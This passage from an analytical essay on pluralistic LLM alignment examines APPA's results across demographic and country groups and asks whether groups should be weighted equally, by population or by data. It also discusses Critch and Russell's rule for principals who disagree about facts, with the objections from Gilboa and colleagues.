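| | Llama | 0.722 / 0.601 | 0.859 / 0.824 | 0.856 / 0.811 | 0.872 / 0.841 |
| US groups, ranking | Gemma | 0.471 / 0.318 | 0.518 / 0.309 | 0.500 / 0.312 | 0.503 / 0.315 |
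| | Llama | 0.402 / 0.253 | 0.475 / 0.270 | 0.434 / 0.294 | 0.499 / 0.285 |
| | Qwen | 0.366 / 0.239 | 0.424 / 0.210 | 0.428 / 0.237 | 0.450 / 0.230 |

Srewa and colleagues report that APPA improved the worst-off group's score by up to 28% over averaging. The largest gain was in Gemma's ranking of countries' answers, where the score was 0.359 with averaging and 0.461 with APPA. Gains in the other ten comparisons ranged from 2% to 22%. The 28% is partly due to averaging's poor result, which was below the 0.434 that Gemma scored for its worst-off country before any fine-tuning. APPA's gain over that original model was only 6%.

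APPA's results were weakest on the American groups. In the ranking test, the worst-off group scored higher under the minimum rule than under APPA with Llama and Qwen. With Gemma and Qwen, the worst-off group had scored slightly higher before RLHF, when the model had learned only the majority's answers. These scores are all between 0.21 and 0.32, close to what random rankings of four options would get. When Qwen predicted the American groups' shares, the minimum rule averaged 0.823 and APPA 0.780, a gap that Srewa and colleagues attribute to Qwen's small size.

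The results give reason to doubt that the weights explain most of APPA's advantage. APPA had a higher average score than the average rule in ten of the eleven rows, although that rule rewards the average score. With Qwen, the average rule left the countries' average score slightly lower than before RLHF. This suggests that training under the average rule often fell short of its objective. APPA's weights were also sometimes nearly equal. When Gemma predicted countries' shares under the average rule, the worst-off country was 0.027 below the average. At that distance, APPA would give it only about 1.3 times the weight of a typical country. In Gemma's ranking test the distance was 0.11, enough to triple the weight, so adaptive weighting is a more plausible explanation there. Srewa and colleagues report one result per configuration and give no measure of how much the scores vary between runs.

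The fairness index can also overstate how equal the scores are. For Gemma's predictions of countries' shares, the index rose from 0.940 before RLHF to 0.999 with APPA, but the gap between the average and the worst-off country grew from 0.007 to 0.018. Every country's score may have improved, but the worst-off country's improved by less than the average.

Both the rewards and the final scores rely on PluralLLM's predictions, because many countries answered only some of the questions. If PluralLLM makes an unusual group look more like the others than it is, the group's reported score will be too high. The conflict may also be fairly mild. If half the groups unanimously chose one of two answers and the other half unanimously chose the other, an evenly split prediction would score 0.69 with every group on the measure used for countries' shares. APPA's worst-off countries scored between 0.81 and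 0.84, so their opinions cannot have been that far apart on most questions.

### Data, people or groups?

The average rule gives every group the same weight, and APPA starts from equality too. That choice deserves as much attention as the formula that follows it. APPA's results for individual countries cover Nigeria, Argentina, Egypt, Australia, the United States, Canada, Germany and India. Using approximate populations for 2024, equal standing and equal influence per person would give these weights:

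| Country | People (millions) | Weight by population | Weight as one of eight equals |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 1,450 | 61.9% | 12.5% |
| United States | 345 | 14.7% | 12.5% |
| Nigeria | 233 | 9.9% | 12.5% |
| Egypt | 117 | 5.0% | 12.5% |
| Germany | 85 | 3.6% | 12.5% |
| Argentina | 46 | 2.0% | 12.5% |
| Canada | 40 | 1.7% | 12.5% |
| Australia | 27 | 1.2% | 12.5% |

Suppose 80% of Indians agree with some statement but only 40% of people in each of the other countries do. A model that minimises the weighted squared error will predict 65% agreement under population weights and 45% under equal weights, so the choice of weights determines whether the predicted majority is for or against the statement. Minimising the largest error for any country gives 60%.

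Weighting by data volume would be a third option, but a poor one for these surveys. Each data point records what share of a country chose a particular answer to a particular question, so a country's data volume depends on how many questions its survey included, not on how many people live there or even how many took part. Some newer systems still use such weights, including the one in *Collaborative Personalized Preference Alignment for LLMs under Data Deficiency* (Yang, Yuan and Yang, 2026). It groups clients with compatible preferences and trains a shared starting point for each group, weighting each client by its share of the group's data. Every client then adapts that starting point with 20 examples of its own. Weighting by data volume is easier to defend within a group than across all clients, because clients in a group already want similar things.

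Weighting groups by population treats people equally, which seems right for a public service that individuals use. Weighting countries equally would give one Australian as much influence as about 54 Indians. Equal weights make more sense when the groups are the parties to an agreement, as states or companies may be, and each could refuse to take part.

Equal standing also depends on who draws up the list of groups, just as equal client weights depend on who registers as a client. The American groups overlap, since one person can be male, white, Protestant and Republican. If the list has six income bands but only two sexes, income gets three times the total weight of sex. Adaptive weights do not solve this problem. Like other rules that respond to reported losses, they also reward groups that exaggerate their losses. Under APPA, a group that subtracted 0.3 from all its scores would eventually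 get about 20 times the weight it would have had with its true scores.

### When principals also disagree about facts

Groups that want different things may also disagree about what will happen. Harsanyi's theorem, which supports a fixed weighted sum of utilities, assumes that everyone agrees on the probabilities. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, dropped that assumption and worked out what happens when several principals share a machine that acts for them over time.

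Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, describe a robot that divides a cake between Alice and Bob. Each gets a utility of 30 from the whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. If the robot always splits the cake evenly, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Both therefore prefer the second policy, although neither cares about the colour.

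A robot that sees the cake and then maximises a fixed weighted sum of the two people's utilities cannot follow this policy. With equal weights it always splits the cake, because two halves are worth 40 in total and a whole cake is worth only 30. With very unequal weights it always favours the same person.

The correct rule follows from how the principals evaluate a policy in advance. If the robot may also choose between policies at random, every Pareto optimal policy maximises w_A E_A[U_A] + w_B E_B[U_B] for some fixed weights, where each expectation uses that person's own beliefs. Alice's expectation is a sum over possible observations o, each multiplied by the probability P_A(o) that she gives it, and Bob's is similar. After seeing o, the robot should therefore choose the action that maximises

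w_A P_A(o) E_A[U_A | o] + w_B P_B(o) E_B[U_B | o].

If the initial weights are equal and the cake is red, Alice's weight becomes nine times Bob's, and she gets the whole cake. In general, each principal's weight is multiplied by the probability that principal had given to what the machine observes. If the principals share beliefs, these factors are equal and the relative weights stay fixed, as in Harsanyi's theorem.

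A small advantage in accuracy can eventually give one person almost all the weight. Suppose Alice gives a recurring event a probability of 60%, Bob gives it 50%, and it happens 60% of the time. If they start with equal weights, Alice would typically have 88% of the weight after 100 observations and 99.8% after 300.

In *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, Desai, Critch and Russell tested the rule in a simulated grid. One principal believed that every move would succeed and wanted the agent to reach goal 1. The other believed that moves would fail 20% of the time and wanted goal 2. When all moves succeeded, the agent at first headed for goal 2, but turned towards goal 1 after eight moves had multiplied the first principal's relative weight by about six. When moves could fail, the first move failed. The first principal had given this a probability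 of zero, so its weight fell permanently to zero.

### Should better forecasts earn more influence?

The theorem assumes that Alice and Bob know each other's beliefs and still disagree. If Bob has evidence that Alice lacks, she should learn from it before betting against him. The theorem also assumes that they agree on the policy in advance and let the machine carry it out. In the grid experiment, the second principal's expected reward dropped sharply once the agent turned away from goal 2. Desai and colleagues note that a principal in this position may be tempted to end the cooperation.

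Pareto optimality also does not determine the starting weights, and Critch points out that his rule ignores what each side could get without an agreement. A reviewer for NIPS (2018), the conference that published the grid experiment, doubted that people would insist on Pareto optimality, since they often prefer a fairer outcome. The reviewer also objected that principals may be unable or unwilling to state their beliefs precisely.

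The cake example shows that lying about beliefs can pay off under this rule, although another reviewer thought the rule would discourage cheating because people with accurate beliefs gain influence. If Alice claims to be only 50% sure that the cake is red, a red cake still gives her five times Bob's weight, so she gets all of it. But a green cake gives Bob only 1.8 times her weight, which is too little for him to get more than half. By her real beliefs, she expects 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 20 = 29 instead of 27.

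A deeper objection is that agreement based on contradictory beliefs may not be worth respecting. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, describe two gentlemen who both want to fight a duel. Each values winning at 1, no duel at 0 and losing at −5, and each is at least 85% sure that he will win. They agree only because at least one of them is badly wrong about his chances. Following Mongin, Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler call this spurious unanimity and argue that it gives society no reason to favour the duel.

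They would apply the Pareto condition only to choices for which everyone agrees on the probabilities. Society's utility is then a weighted sum of individual utilities, and its beliefs are a separate weighted average of individual beliefs. With equal weights, the robot would split the cake whatever its colour. The bet also lacks support under a later test, from *No‐Betting‐Pareto Dominance* (Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler, 2014), in which a unanimous preference counts only if some shared belief could justify it for everyone. No shared belief could justify the bet, because Alice would prefer it to half a cake only if the chance of a red cake were at least two-thirds, and Bob only if that chance were at most one-third.

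If society keeps beliefs and utilities separate and updates its averaged belief on new evidence, the people who predicted that evidence best gain influence over what society expects, but not over whose interests count. This seems the better rule for a public service, since being wrong about the future does not make someone's welfare less important. But two companies or states that could each build their own system might race each other instead. Critch and Russell want joint ownership to be attractive enough to prevent such a race, and a policy that both sides prefer in advance may help.

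A server could separate beliefs from aims only if it collected them separately. Survey answers usually combine the two. For example, someone's view on Germany's influence in the EU depends both on what they think that influence does and on what they want for Europe. PluralLLM predicts only the answer, so neither averaging nor APPA can distinguish a group with different aims from one with different beliefs.
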